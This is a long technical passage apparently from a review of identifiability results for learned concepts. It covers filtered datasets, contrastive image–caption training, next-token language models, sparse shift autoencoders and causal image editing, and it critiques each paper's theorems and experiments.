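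Assuming Gaussian errors fits a collector who wants balls of one particular redness and accepts near misses on either side. But someone who collects "red balls" will usually keep every ball that is red enough, including the reddest. If their cut-off were perfectly sharp, L would be the same for all the balls they kept, so the data would show which balls count as red but not how red they are. Rajendran and colleagues chose Gaussian errors because they are conventional, and expect similar results for other distributions, with different proofs. The errors must also have the same variance whenever the collector judges the same atom, and they must not depend on anything else in the picture. The older technique with 2n + 1 datasets doesn't require equal variance, but the number of atoms must be known in advance.

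The datasets must also be varied enough. With n + 1 filtered datasets, they almost certainly are if the target values are drawn at random from a continuous range and any n rows of M are linearly independent. But people who label pictures tend to reuse the same few values. Someone collecting "red balls", "large balls" and "large red balls" probably means the same shade of red both times, in which case the third dataset adds nothing. To meet this condition, they would have to collect dark red balls in one dataset and pale red ones in another.

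The last premise is that for any two atoms, at least one dataset filters for the first and not the second. Someone who only selects balls for being both large and red cannot tell which property is which. The premise does not directly restrict the population, so redness and size may be strongly correlated there. However, the theorem assumes unlimited data. If almost all large balls are red, a finite sample will contain very few pictures of large blue ones, and any estimate of L for those pictures will be poor.

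Variation in the datasets and normally distributed errors seem the hardest premises to meet with existing data, because the captions and labels were not written for such filtering. Someone who collects new data could come much closer to meeting both by asking annotators for several degrees of each concept.

### What filtering cannot replace

Filtering a collection for a concept gives different data from changing the concept. For the balloons that turn paler as they stretch, suppose that redness and size both have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of −0.8. Rajendran and colleagues describe three ways to define a dataset for a concept. With a target redness of 2 and an error variance of 1, each gives a different average size.

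| How the dataset arises | Average redness | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep balloons whose redness seems to be 2 (the definition in the theorem) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Choose balloons so that their redness is spread around 2, with the sizes that usually go with it | 2 | −1.6 |
| Set the redness to values around 2 and draw everything else from the whole population | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the average redness is below the target because very red balloons are rare, so most of the balloons that pass the filter are less red ones that the collector misjudged. The third row corresponds loosely to an intervention in which someone paints the balloons, which would not change their size. The filtered dataset correctly shows that redder balloons tend to be smaller, but it does not show the effect of painting them.

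Without interventions, the theorem also gives no way to tell whether size affects redness or the reverse. Rajendran and colleagues accept this limit and do not treat concepts as causal variables joined by a graph. They point out that without a causal model, it may not even be clear what an intervention is. Their approach needs no interventions, so it covers concepts that nobody can manipulate, such as extraversion. Many theorems in causal representation learning require perfect interventions, which are hard to carry out. If the chosen concepts are causes, recovering them still helps, because researchers can then use ordinary methods for finding causal relations between observed variables, which is still hard but simpler than the original problem.

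How much this loss matters depends on what the explanation is for. Researchers can test whether a classifier uses redness by editing its activations, which requires knowing how to read redness from them but not what causes redness in the world. But to find out what the classifier would have predicted if a particular woman had worn makeup, they need to know what else makeup would have changed in the photograph. Bjøru and colleagues got different answers to that question depending on whether they included those effects.

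The concepts get all their human meaning from the person who filters the pictures, so the method cannot discover a concept that nobody has thought of. If this person also recorded their judgement of every picture in the unfiltered collection, ordinary regression would recover redness directly, because the random errors average out. The theorem is therefore most useful when only the selected collections are available, as when hospitals admitted patients without recording precisely why.

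### Tests on artificial data

Rajendran and colleagues first tested the approach on data whose true concepts they knew. They drew z from a mixture of three bell curves and turned it into observations with either a linear map or a small neural network. They then created n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 samples each.

The method trains a classifier for each filtered dataset to distinguish it from the unfiltered one. All the classifiers share an encoder that computes the concept values. Each has its own last layer, which can only compute a quadratic function of those values, the same form as L. An optimal classifier's output must match L, so training pushes the encoder towards the true concepts.

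| Atoms | Latent dimension | Linear mixing: R² | MCC | Nonlinear mixing: R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

In the first three rows, the main results, the method keeps almost all the information about the concepts (R² of 0.94 to 0.99) and mostly separates them (MCC of 0.86 to 0.98). In the lower rows, from the appendix, recovery tends to get worse as the latent dimension grows. Under the theorem, the number of datasets need not increase with the latent dimension, but the same isn't guaranteed for the number of samples. Even 25 dimensions is far fewer than a photograph would need.

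The test is also easier than the problem in the theorem, because the researchers designed the last layer with knowledge of the concepts in each filter. It may not match the theorem's conditions either. The appendix calls the concepts in the filters atomic. If this means that each dataset was filtered for a single atom, n + 1 datasets are too few for two or more atoms, since the theorem would need two datasets for each atom. The good scores would then show that the method can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

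### Tests on CLIP embeddings

Captions act a little like filters. Internet images captioned "a dog" are selected for one concept, and those captioned "a red flower" are selected for two. CLIP learns from such pairs of images and captions, so Rajendran and colleagues asked whether its embeddings have the structure their theory describes.

They used Shapes3D, the collection of computer-drawn objects, and two CLIP models, one with a vision transformer and one with an older type of network. The images vary in six properties: the object's shape, size and hue, the angle of the scene, and the hues of the floor and the wall. To find a direction for shape, they trained a linear classifier for every pair of shapes and averaged the resulting directions. They then calculated the dot product of this direction with the embeddings of images they had not used for training.

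The values for shape cluster around four numbers, one each for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids, as they should if each shape lies close to its own plane. Size and the angle of the scene also fit well. The three hues fit less well, and Rajendran and colleagues suggest that hue may not be atomic, since describing a colour usually takes at least two numbers.

If two models both recover a concept up to scale and shift, their values for it should be linearly related. The correlation between the two CLIP models was 0.95 for shape, 0.83 to 0.86 for the hues, −0.70 for the angle and only 0.53 for size. The negative correlation for the angle is consistent with the theorem, which allows the scale factor to be negative.

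The angle result shows why a person should still check what a direction means. The direction's values follow the absolute size of the angle, so turning the scene 30 degrees to the left gives much the same value as turning it 30 degrees to the right. The variable (s − 3)² has the same problem. Two models can learn the same variable of this kind, and it would still not be the concept the user has in mind.

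These tests support the linear premise for simple computer-drawn scenes, but they are weak evidence that filtering makes concepts recoverable. The researchers found the directions using labels for every image, so the clusters mainly show that a linear classifier can read the properties. Some agreement between the models is also expected, because both sets of values were fitted to the same labels. A stricter test would check whether the models also agree about differences among images of the same shape. Rajendran and colleagues warn that the results do not explain how CLIP behaves, because its training objective does not directly match their theory.

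### Steering a language model

The last experiment applies the idea to a text-only language model. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, makes a model's answers more truthful by adding a vector to the outputs of some of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens. One way to calculate this vector is to average the differences between the model's activations on true and false answers to the same questions.

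Rajendran and colleagues use their framework to explain why the average works. If truthfulness is a linear concept, the difference between a true and a false answer contains a step from "false" to "true", plus whatever else differs between the two sentences. The step is the same for every pair, while the rest varies with the question and should average out over many questions. They present this as an informal argument, not a theorem.

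This led them to modify the method to give more weight to training questions that resemble the current one, since any weighted average of the differences should contain the same step towards truth. The vector then changes with the question, and the model can compute it by multiplying with a fixed "steering matrix". They tested this with the multiple-choice questions on LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The last column of the table shows how much the method changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text (the KL divergence, where 0 means no change).

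| What the method adds to the activations | Correct answers | Change in other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random direction | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Direction from a probe | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Average difference (earlier method) | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Steering matrix | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The steering matrix has the highest accuracy, but it leads the earlier method by 0.7 percentage points, and its results varied by about 2 points over three runs. It also disturbs the model more, raising the model's loss on ordinary text from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the earlier method. Without a comparison at equal disturbance, it is unclear whether the matrix is better or just a stronger intervention.

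The experiment does not test the theorem, since it uses no filtered datasets and assumes that truthfulness is linear. Some evidence also suggests that truthfulness is not a single atom. Inference-Time Intervention reports that a second probe, trained perpendicular to the first direction found, could still distinguish true answers from false ones quite well. Rajendran and colleagues took this as a reason to use a matrix. They call their own experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair.

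### Later theorems

In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) try to avoid the linear premise and the Gaussian filter. They say Rajendran and colleagues' theorem recovers concepts only up to a linear transformation. This understates the result, because the theorem does separate the atoms, but the objection to its premises still applies. Zheng, Xie and Zhang instead compare classes. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Under conditions on how the classes vary, comparing the two separates the concepts unique to sharks from "ocean" and "shell".

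That comparison leaves "predator" and "sleek body" as a single block. Separating them requires more classes, such as one with a sleek body that is not a predator. If the classes are diverse enough, the theorem recovers every concept that differs between classes, up to order and an invertible function of each. It also recovers which concepts belong to which class. If the classes are diverse enough for only some concepts, the guarantee still holds for those. The conditions on filtered datasets, by contrast, must hold for all the chosen atoms at once.

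Using labelled classes requires assuming that concepts are independent within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is natural, since wings and feathers are related in general but become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. That may be true of having wings and feathers, but it is less plausible for properties that vary by degree. Among birds, larger bodies go with larger wings, and among the balloons, larger ones are paler. The filtering approach allows such links because p can be almost any distribution. Filtering therefore seems the better starting point for concepts that vary by degree and depend on one another, although labelled classes are much easier to find.

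*Concept Modulation Models*, which shares a co-author with the paper behind the filtering theorem, gives a common framework for such results. An attribute, such as a filter or an intervention, selects a distribution over concepts, and the concepts generate the data. The main tool is again the log ratio between the distribution under one condition and the distribution under a reference condition. The framework also addresses when the observed datasets determine what an unseen one would look like. For this, the relations between log ratios that hold for the observed conditions must also hold for the new one.

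In the ball example, suppose we have the datasets for r = 2 and s = 2, and the collector's errors for redness and size are independent. Then L for the combined filter at the same targets is the sum of L for the two datasets. So we can work out which pictures the combined dataset would contain, and in what proportions, without collecting it. This is also why the combined dataset added nothing when we tried to use it to recover the concepts.

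## What contrastive and next-token training already identify

CLIP trains on images with their captions, and language models train on texts with their next tokens. This training was not designed to recover latent variables, and it uses no interventions or datasets filtered by concept. Several groups have nevertheless proved that it would recover something about the variables behind the data if it reached its optimum.

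### The part an image shares with its caption

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul et al., 2023) divides the variables behind an image–caption pair into three kinds. Content variables are the same in both. Style variables appear in both but may differ, as when a ball is orange in the image but red in the caption. The remaining variables, such as camera noise or the caption's phrasing, affect only the image or only the caption and must be independent of all the others. One smooth, invertible function produces the image from its variables, and another produces the caption.

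The proof replaces CLIP's loss with a simpler one. The image encoder g₁ and the text encoder g₂ each output n numbers between 0 and 1, where n is the number of content variables, and training minimises

E‖g₁(image) − g₂(caption)‖ − ½[H(g₁(image)) + H(g₂(caption))]

The first term is the average distance between the two vectors in a pair. H is the entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when the vectors fill the range evenly. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and two encoders reach it only if every image has the same vector as its caption and the vectors fill the range evenly.

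Suppose the captions mention a ball's colour but never its size, which is independent of colour. As in the multiview method, the two vectors can match only on what the image and caption share, so the image encoder has to ignore size. It can't also ignore redness, because a constant output would have an entropy of minus infinity. The encoder therefore outputs some rescaled version of redness, such as its percentile among all balls.

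If the captions mention both properties, the theorem guarantees only that the encoders recover them together as a block, not that they separate them. Let redness r and size s again be independent and follow bell curves. Their percentiles fill the square evenly, so encoders that output those percentiles have a loss of zero. But p = r + s and q = r − s are also independent and follow bell curves, so encoders that output the percentiles of p and q have a loss of zero too.

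Even the claim about the block is slightly too strong, because the last step of the proof infers that an encoder with smooth and evenly spread output never gives two different contents the same vector. An earlier version of *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relied on the same inference, but the revised version gives a counterexample. Its encoder wraps the square of redness and size percentiles twice around a disc, then reshapes the disc into a square. The loss is still zero, yet a ball at the 20th percentile for size gets the same vector as an equally red ball at the 70th.

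The counterexample also meets Daunhawer and colleagues' assumptions, so it limits their theorem too. At the optimum, the encoder's output still depends only on the content, and for almost every ball, a small change in either or both variables changes that output. But the encoder is not guaranteed to give different outputs for balls that are far apart in those variables. Cai and colleagues add that the simpler loss and the real contrastive loss need not have the same optimum, even with infinitely large batches.

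Daunhawer and colleagues used the real loss in their experiments. In simulations, they could predict the content from the learned vectors with an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, so these encoders did not merge distant cases. The R² for private variables was 0.00. The R² for style was also 0.00 when all variables were independent, but it rose to between 0.56 and 0.89 when the variables depended on one another.

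Daunhawer and colleagues also trained encoders on 125,000 computer-drawn scenes with captions made from templates. The object's shape and position were content, its colour was style, and its rotation, the spotlight and the background colour were private to the image. Vectors with at least three or four coordinates encoded shape and position well, and longer vectors also encoded colour. Vectors of any length mostly left out the image's private variables. Which of five phrasings a caption used could be predicted from the text vectors with 48–80% accuracy, where chance is 20%. Daunhawer and colleagues attribute this to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem assumes continuous variables.

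CLIP's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and nobody knows how many content variables there are. We should therefore expect the vectors to contain anything images and captions even partly share, not only what they share exactly.

### Captions that omit details or get them wrong

Cai and colleagues study what happens to variables that captions omit or misstate. In their model, the variables that people could describe may influence one another in any way. They prove that, at the optimum of the simpler loss, the vectors depend only on the variables that captions mention and never misstate.

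This result concerns what the encoder computes, but its output may still predict other variables. If the large balls in a collection are mostly red, an encoder that computes only redness also gives a good clue to size. A simulation with ten describable variables shows how large this effect can be. The captions mentioned eight of the variables, with random errors added to two of those eight 75% of the time. The table gives the R² for predicting each kind of variable from the image vectors.

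| Variable | Independent variables | Dependent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned correctly | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mentioned with frequent errors | 0.00–0.01 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Omitted | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Private to the image | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With dependent variables, a probe would find the omitted ones fairly well, although the captions never mentioned them.

The pattern was similar for photographs of real objects with captions generated from their labels, even though the labelled factors were discrete. Omissions can also be useful. In the simulations, leaving two variables out of the captions made a classifier more robust to shifts in them, because the vectors no longer depended on those variables.

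The theorem is less informative about ordinary captions, which mention a given property only sometimes. It assumes that every caption in a dataset covers the same variables, and it completely excludes any variable that captions have a nonzero chance of getting wrong. The experiments used high error rates, so they don't show what effect a few mistakes would have.

Cai and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image–text pairs, for 146 visual concepts in 15 groups. On average, 2.16% of captions mentioned a given colour and 1.63% a given object, but only 0.0003% mentioned a given stereotype. Two OpenCLIP models trained on this collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits, which captions rarely mention. This fits the theory, but emotions may also be harder to see. The percentages don't show how often a caption omits a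 colour that its picture contains.

### Keeping what the caption leaves out

An explanation may need the size of the ball even if no caption mentions it. FAnchor, the method in *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026), therefore keeps both the information that the modalities share and the information private to each. It leaves the pretrained encoders unchanged and adds small networks that split each embedding into a shared vector and a private one.

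To learn the shared vectors, FAnchor averages them across all modalities to form an anchor for each example. Training pulls each modality's shared vector towards the anchor and pushes the anchors of different examples apart. With five modalities, this takes five comparisons per example instead of the ten needed to compare every pair. To learn the private vectors, FAnchor first reconstructs each embedding from the anchor alone, then adds a correction computed from the private vector. This encourages the private vector to encode information missing from the anchor.

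Vo and colleagues prove that the shared vectors identify the shared variables as a block, for any number of modalities. The guarantee does not cover the private vectors. The proof follows Daunhawer and colleagues' outline and also uses a simplified loss. The wrapped square appears to satisfy the proof's stated assumptions, so this guarantee should probably also be read as local.

In one test, captions described the shape, texture and colour of computer-drawn objects, but the images were grey. With enough coordinates, the shared vectors predicted shape and texture almost perfectly, and the private text vectors predicted colour perfectly. The separation was incomplete, because with 64 coordinates the private text vectors still predicted the shared texture with up to 46% accuracy, where chance is 10%. With earlier methods, that accuracy exceeded 90%. On real videos with sound, private vectors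 that predicted their own labels better also contained more shared information, whichever method produced them.

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the shared vectors help distinguish correct captions from decoys with one word changed. For each image, the models ranked a set of captions that included both. FAnchor ranked a decoy first for 7–11% of the images, compared with 23–30% for a CLIP model with retrained projections. But FAnchor ranked a correct caption first only about as often as CLIP did (46–48% against 44–47%), because it more often ranked other wrong captions first. Without decoys, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 58.6% of the images, against 50.7% for FAnchor.

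### Beyond the block

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, obtain a finer result by making stronger assumptions about how the variables are distributed. They also object to using directed graphs for image–text data. Some pairs arise when a person describes a picture and others when a program draws a picture from a description, so no single causal direction fits a large collection. Their "latent partial causal model" therefore uses an undirected link to connect the image variables z_x with the text variables z_t. The image and the text also each have private variables.

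In the first version of the model, z_x and z_t are points on a sphere. All values of z_x are equally likely, and for a given z_x the density of z_t is proportional to

exp(k · z_t·z_x)

This distribution is a kind of bell curve on the sphere, centred on z_x. CLIP also uses an exponential to turn dot products between vectors of length 1 into probabilities. At the optimum the two formulas agree, which requires the encoder to preserve dot products between latent points. Only rotations and reflections do this, so the encoder recovers the latent variables up to a linear map. In the second version, the points lie in a box and the density falls with distance. The encoder then recovers each variable separately, up to order, scale and shift, but only if its outputs also lie in a box. CLIP's outputs lie on a sphere, so this second result does not cover it.

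In simulations of the sphere, a linear regression predicted the true variables from the learned vectors with an R² of 0.995. The R² stayed between 0.885 and 0.994 when the researchers changed the distributions or the shape of the space. This R² does not measure whether the learned vectors keep the variables separate.

To separate them, Liu, Zhang and colleagues apply independent component analysis (ICA) to CLIP's embeddings. The theorem gives little support for this step. It assumes an evenly covered sphere and a link between z_x and z_t, both of which look the same after any rotation. If these assumptions held exactly, ICA could not single out one rotation, just as with two bell curves. It can find meaningful components in CLIP only because the real embeddings depart from those assumptions.

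They tested the idea on CelebA face photographs by computing ICA components of CLIP's embeddings, training a decoder to turn the components back into faces, and changing one component at a time. They found 16 attributes this way, 4 of which appear in the paper's main figure. The changes suggest that some directions in CLIP's embeddings correspond to visible properties of faces.

However, the test relies on judging the components by eye, and no one knows the true latent variables of these photographs. The decoder may also contribute to the result, since it learned from faces and could add features that usually go together. A stronger test would score the components against CelebA's labels and compare the scores with those of randomly rotated components. Even a good score would show only that the components match labelled attributes, not that they are the variables that produced the photographs.

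Liu, Zhang and colleagues also report that ICA helps when labels are scarce. With two labelled images per class on ImageNet, the accuracy of a linear classifier on one CLIP model rose from 45.0% to 45.5% with ICA alone and to 46.6% with PCA followed by ICA. On four altered versions of ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 34.4% and 37.1%, respectively. These gains may not come from separating the variables, because the version of ICA they used normally begins by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance, which can itself help a classifier. The rotation that follows should make no difference to a linear classifier with the usual penalty on squared weights.

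### Concepts in next-token prediction

For language models, *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that concepts are discrete, such as a text's language or topic, and may influence one another in any way. A combination c of concept values generates both the context x and the next token y. Different combinations can produce the same text, but the paper's approximation improves as the combination can be inferred from the text with greater certainty.

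A language model computes the probability of each token from the dot product of a representation f(x) with a fixed vector for that token. If training is optimal, these probabilities are the true ones. Bayes' rule then relates them to the concepts, because for every combination c

log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

Now average both sides over c with the weights p(c | y), which do not depend on the context. The first term on the right becomes a weighted sum of the values log p(c | x), and the second becomes a constant for each token. The third is treated as an error. Subtracting the equation for a reference token removes the constant that makes the model's probabilities add up to 1. If the token vectors are varied enough, we can solve the resulting equations for the representation:

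f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket is a list with one entry for every combination of concepts, A is a matrix, and b is a constant vector. The representation is thus roughly linear in the log probabilities of these combinations, given the context.

If the only concept is whether a text is in French, the formula gives a single direction, and the position along it is the logarithm of the odds that the text is French. This is 0 when the probability is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Adding a steering vector shifts the position by a fixed amount, which multiplies the odds by a constant. The theory explains why both steering and linear probes can work. It also implies that a higher score for "red" would mean that the text leaves less doubt that a ball is red, not that the ball is redder.

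The formula does not separate the concepts. Thirteen yes-or-no concepts have 8,192 combinations, so a representation with 4,096 coordinates cannot determine every entry in the list. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives an approximation in which the representation mixes the log-probabilities of individual concepts rather than combinations. Thirteen concepts then require only 13 log odds, but a method still has to unmix them.

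The error term is the weakest part of the argument. To make it vanish, Liu, Gong and colleagues assume that replacing one reference token with another hardly changes which concepts we infer, so that log p(c | x, y) is nearly equal for both. They argue that this is reasonable because a token usually depends on only a few concepts. But if the assumption held for every combination of concepts and every context, Bayes' rule would make the odds between the two tokens nearly the same in every context. Since f(x) is computed from those odds, the representation would have almost nothing to encode. "Red" and "blue", for example, could not both be reference tokens, because choosing between them changes what we infer about the ball. Liu, Gong and colleagues say the condition applies to the combinations relevant to a given text, which is more plausible, but their formula does not include this restriction.

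The tests on real models support the theory only weakly. The researchers used 27 pairs from earlier work, each differing in one yes-or-no concept. For each concept, they compared the difference between the pair's representations with the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept. In Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, the difference vector aligned closely with the classifier weights for the same concept and much less with those for other concepts. Some of this is expected even without the theory, because the classifiers learned from the same pairs and unrelated vectors with thousands of coordinates are usually almost perpendicular.

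Liu, Gong and colleagues also trained four types of sparse autoencoder on Pythia models. For each concept, they chose the unit that correlated best with the classifier's probability, but the average correlation was still below 0.8 for every type of autoencoder. All these tests used text. An LMM predicts tokens in the same way, so a similar formula might hold when the context includes an image, but that would need its own test.

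### Close to the optimum is not enough

All these theorems describe a model at the exact optimum of its loss, with unlimited data. For contrastive training, each of the theories above implies that the average image vector and the average caption vector coincide at that optimum. In CLIP they differ, which is known as the modality gap, so either training stopped well short of the theoretical optimum or the data violate the assumptions.

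In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models from a family that includes next-token language models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood and still have dissimilar representations. They saw the same thing in models trained on CIFAR-10.

This can happen with rare tokens. Suppose a token's true probability in some context is one in a million, and the model gives it one in a billion. This raises the expected loss in that context by only about 0.000006. But the argument for language models uses the logarithm of the probability, which is off by 6.9, more than the difference between a 50% and a 99% chance that a text is French.

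Nielsen and colleagues define a different distance between models' predictions and prove that models close by this measure have similar representations. In synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Larger models may therefore come closer to what the theorems describe, but a low training loss does not show that a particular model does.

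## Concepts from paired inputs, and causal graphs proposed by a model

Ordinary training guarantees little about single concepts, so some researchers add information after a model is trained, such as pairs of inputs. Two pictures of a ball that differ only in redness give the direction for redness, but whoever collects such pairs has to know the concept beforehand. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs that differ in several unknown concepts.

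### A sparse code for differences

Their example is the two phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". The description, colour and texture change, while the shape and the object stay the same. Nobody labels what changed. The method runs both phrases through a language model and subtracts one activation from the other. If activations are linear in the concepts, z = Ac, then the difference is

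δ = z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

and everything the two phrases share cancels out. This makes superposition less of a problem, because the method only has to deal with the concepts that change in some pair.

A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) then fits a short code a to each difference:

minimise the average of ‖δ − W_d a‖², where a = W_e δ, while a has at most β nonzero entries on average

The full version also has constant offsets. Unlike an ordinary SAE, which encodes the activations themselves, the SSAE has no ReLU, so an entry can be negative when a concept decreases. Each column of W_d is a candidate steering vector.

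With unlimited data, the theorem guarantees that the code recovers the changes in the concepts up to order and scale. The guarantee has several conditions besides linearity:

- None of the changing concepts' directions is a weighted sum of the others, so there can be no more changing concepts than coordinates.
- The code has one entry per changing concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.
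- For any two concepts, some pairs change the first and not the second, and others do the reverse.
- When several concepts change together, the amounts vary continuously and not in fixed proportions.

The third condition resembles the one for filtered datasets, where some dataset had to filter for each atom without the other. It allows many concepts to change at once. With ten concepts, nine could change in every pair, as long as each concept stays the same in some pairs. But with only two concepts, it requires pairs in which each changes alone.

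### Three pairs of balls

Suppose redness has direction u and size has direction v, and we have three pairs of pictures. The table shows the codes for three choices of axes. The last choice keeps u but replaces v with u + 2v, the direction of the third pair.

| Pair | Redness and size | p = r + s and q = r − s | Axes u and u + 2v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redder by 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| Larger by 3 | 0, 3 | 3, −3 | −1.5, 1.5 |
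| Redder by 1 and larger by 2 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Nonzero entries | 4 | 6 | 4 |

All three choices reproduce the differences exactly. Sparsity rules out p and q, which embeddings of single pictures could not do, but three pairs are not enough to rule out the last choice. Another redness-only pair and another size-only pair would rule it out, because the total would be 6 for redness and size and 7 for either choice that uses u + 2v. The difference for every size-only pair lies along v, however large the change, whereas the differences for pairs that change both properties point in many directions if the proportions vary. This is why the theorem needs the fourth condition.

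The method fails if redness and size always change together. If the ratio between the two changes varies from pair to pair, nearly every pair needs two entries whichever axes we choose, so p and q work as well as redness and size. If the ratio is fixed, a single entry for their combination accounts for both changes.

Causal links can produce a similar failure. The balloons that turn paler as they stretch might lose 0.8 units of redness for each unit of size. Painting a balloon changes only its redness, but inflating it always changes both size and redness. The sparsest axes are then u and v − 0.8u, because painting and inflating each change one coordinate. Moving along the second axis makes a balloon larger and paler. This describes inflation correctly, but anyone who used that axis to test whether a classifier relies on size would also change the colour.

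Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that in practice any two prompts drawn at random from a dataset can form a pair. This seems too optimistic for concepts that vary by degree. Two randomly chosen balls would almost always differ at least slightly in both size and redness.

### Tests against ordinary autoencoders

The cleanest check of the theorem used artificial differences with ten known concepts, up to seven of which changed at once. The SSAE recovered the concepts with an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.77 for a linear baseline. The next table shows MCCs between code entries and concept labels for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probe was trained on those labels.

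| What changes, or the dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Masculine to feminine | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or to German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
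| Biographies (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE scores higher than the ordinary SAEs in every row, but mostly by a little. The large lead in the fourth row depends on the model. On Pythia-70M, with the same data, the SSAE scored 0.71 and a publicly available SAE scored 0.70. At least three of the rows vary only one concept, so they don't test whether the method separates concepts. In the third row, gender and language change by fixed steps, which breaks the theorem's condition that concepts change by continuous amounts. The good score there is evidence that the method works in practice, but it doesn't show that the theorem explains why.

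To test steering, the researchers added a learned vector to a text's embedding and compared the result with the embedding of a text in which only the intended concept differed. The SSAE's vectors generally brought the embedding closer to this target than those of ordinary SAEs did, especially when two concepts changed. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. But a high MCC does not ensure good steering. When the code had more entries than there were concepts, the MCC fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the four word-pair datasets, yet steering improved.

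The researchers also steered Gemma's writing towards women and counted pronouns. The SSAE's vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than the vector from a published SAE did. Counting pronouns does not reveal side effects, though. One prompt began with the chief executive of a technology startup announcing something. The executive was leaving in 9 of the 12 steered continuations and in none of the three unsteered ones. The vector may encode more than gender, or the model may associate female executives with resignations. Grammar may also play a part, since "announced her" leads easily to "resignation".

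*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the SSAE work, measured side effects directly. Mueller and colleagues generated about 380,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and made some of these properties correlated. SSAEs had among the best MCCs of the unsupervised methods, and their scores held up as the correlation rose. Two properties that always change together break the third condition, so the theory does not predict this result for complete correlation, although Mueller and colleagues say it does.

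They then steered one concept at a time and divided the effect on it by the summed effects on all the others. This ratio, the selectivity, averaged 0.29 to 0.50 for SSAEs and 0.45 to 0.84 for TopK SAEs, which scored higher in all four comparisons. A selectivity of 0.36 means the side effects add up to almost three times the intended effect, although the sum covers seven to nine other properties, so each may be small. SSAEs were better identified but less selective, which weakens the claim that identifiability leads to selective steering. However, the sentences come from a simple grammar, and the test used only one vector per concept.

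All these experiments use language models, and no one seems to have published an application to images and text. The method would be easy to adapt. For CLIP, subtracting one image embedding from another would cancel any constant offset that separates images from captions. Graphics programs or image editors could supply pairs that differ in a few properties. The assumption of linearity would be harder to satisfy, since Sonthalia and colleagues found that the same change often corresponds to different directions for different kinds of image.

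### Letting a model draw the graph

An SSAE finds directions but no arrows between concepts. For an edited photograph, the arrows matter, because a person standing in dry weather should not have wet hair. Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, get the arrows by asking a vision-language model. Their system has three stages:

1. **Naming concepts and drawing the graph.** Qwen3-VL receives an image and a short description. It lists five main concepts, such as age or weather, and further concepts that would change if these did. It then draws an arrow wherever one concept plausibly influences another, without loops.
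2. **Working out the consequences.** The same model proposes three changes to the scene and follows the arrows to list what else would change. If rain gives way to sunshine, for example, wet hair becomes dry.
3. **Editing the image.** Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images by gradually removing noise, first turns the photograph into noise and then rebuilds it with the new values.

At each step of the rebuilding, the image model estimates the noise to remove. Write ε(x, y) for its estimate for image x and text y, and ε(x) for its estimate without text. The system uses

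ε(x, changed concept) + Σ s · M · [ε(x, affected concept) − ε(x)]

The sum runs over the concepts that are affected according to the graph. For each one, the bracketed term adjusts the image to fit the concept better, s sets the strength of the adjustment, and the mask M limits it to the relevant part of the image. The other concepts get no adjustment, so they should stay the same.

Komanduri and Wu compared this with two standard editing methods on 75 celebrity portraits and 75 everyday scenes. A vision-language model checked whether each edited image showed the expected values. The last column measures how different each edited image looks from the original.

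| Method | Expected values present, portraits | Expected values present, scenes | Average visual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM inversion | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| DDPM inversion | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Graph with masked edits | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

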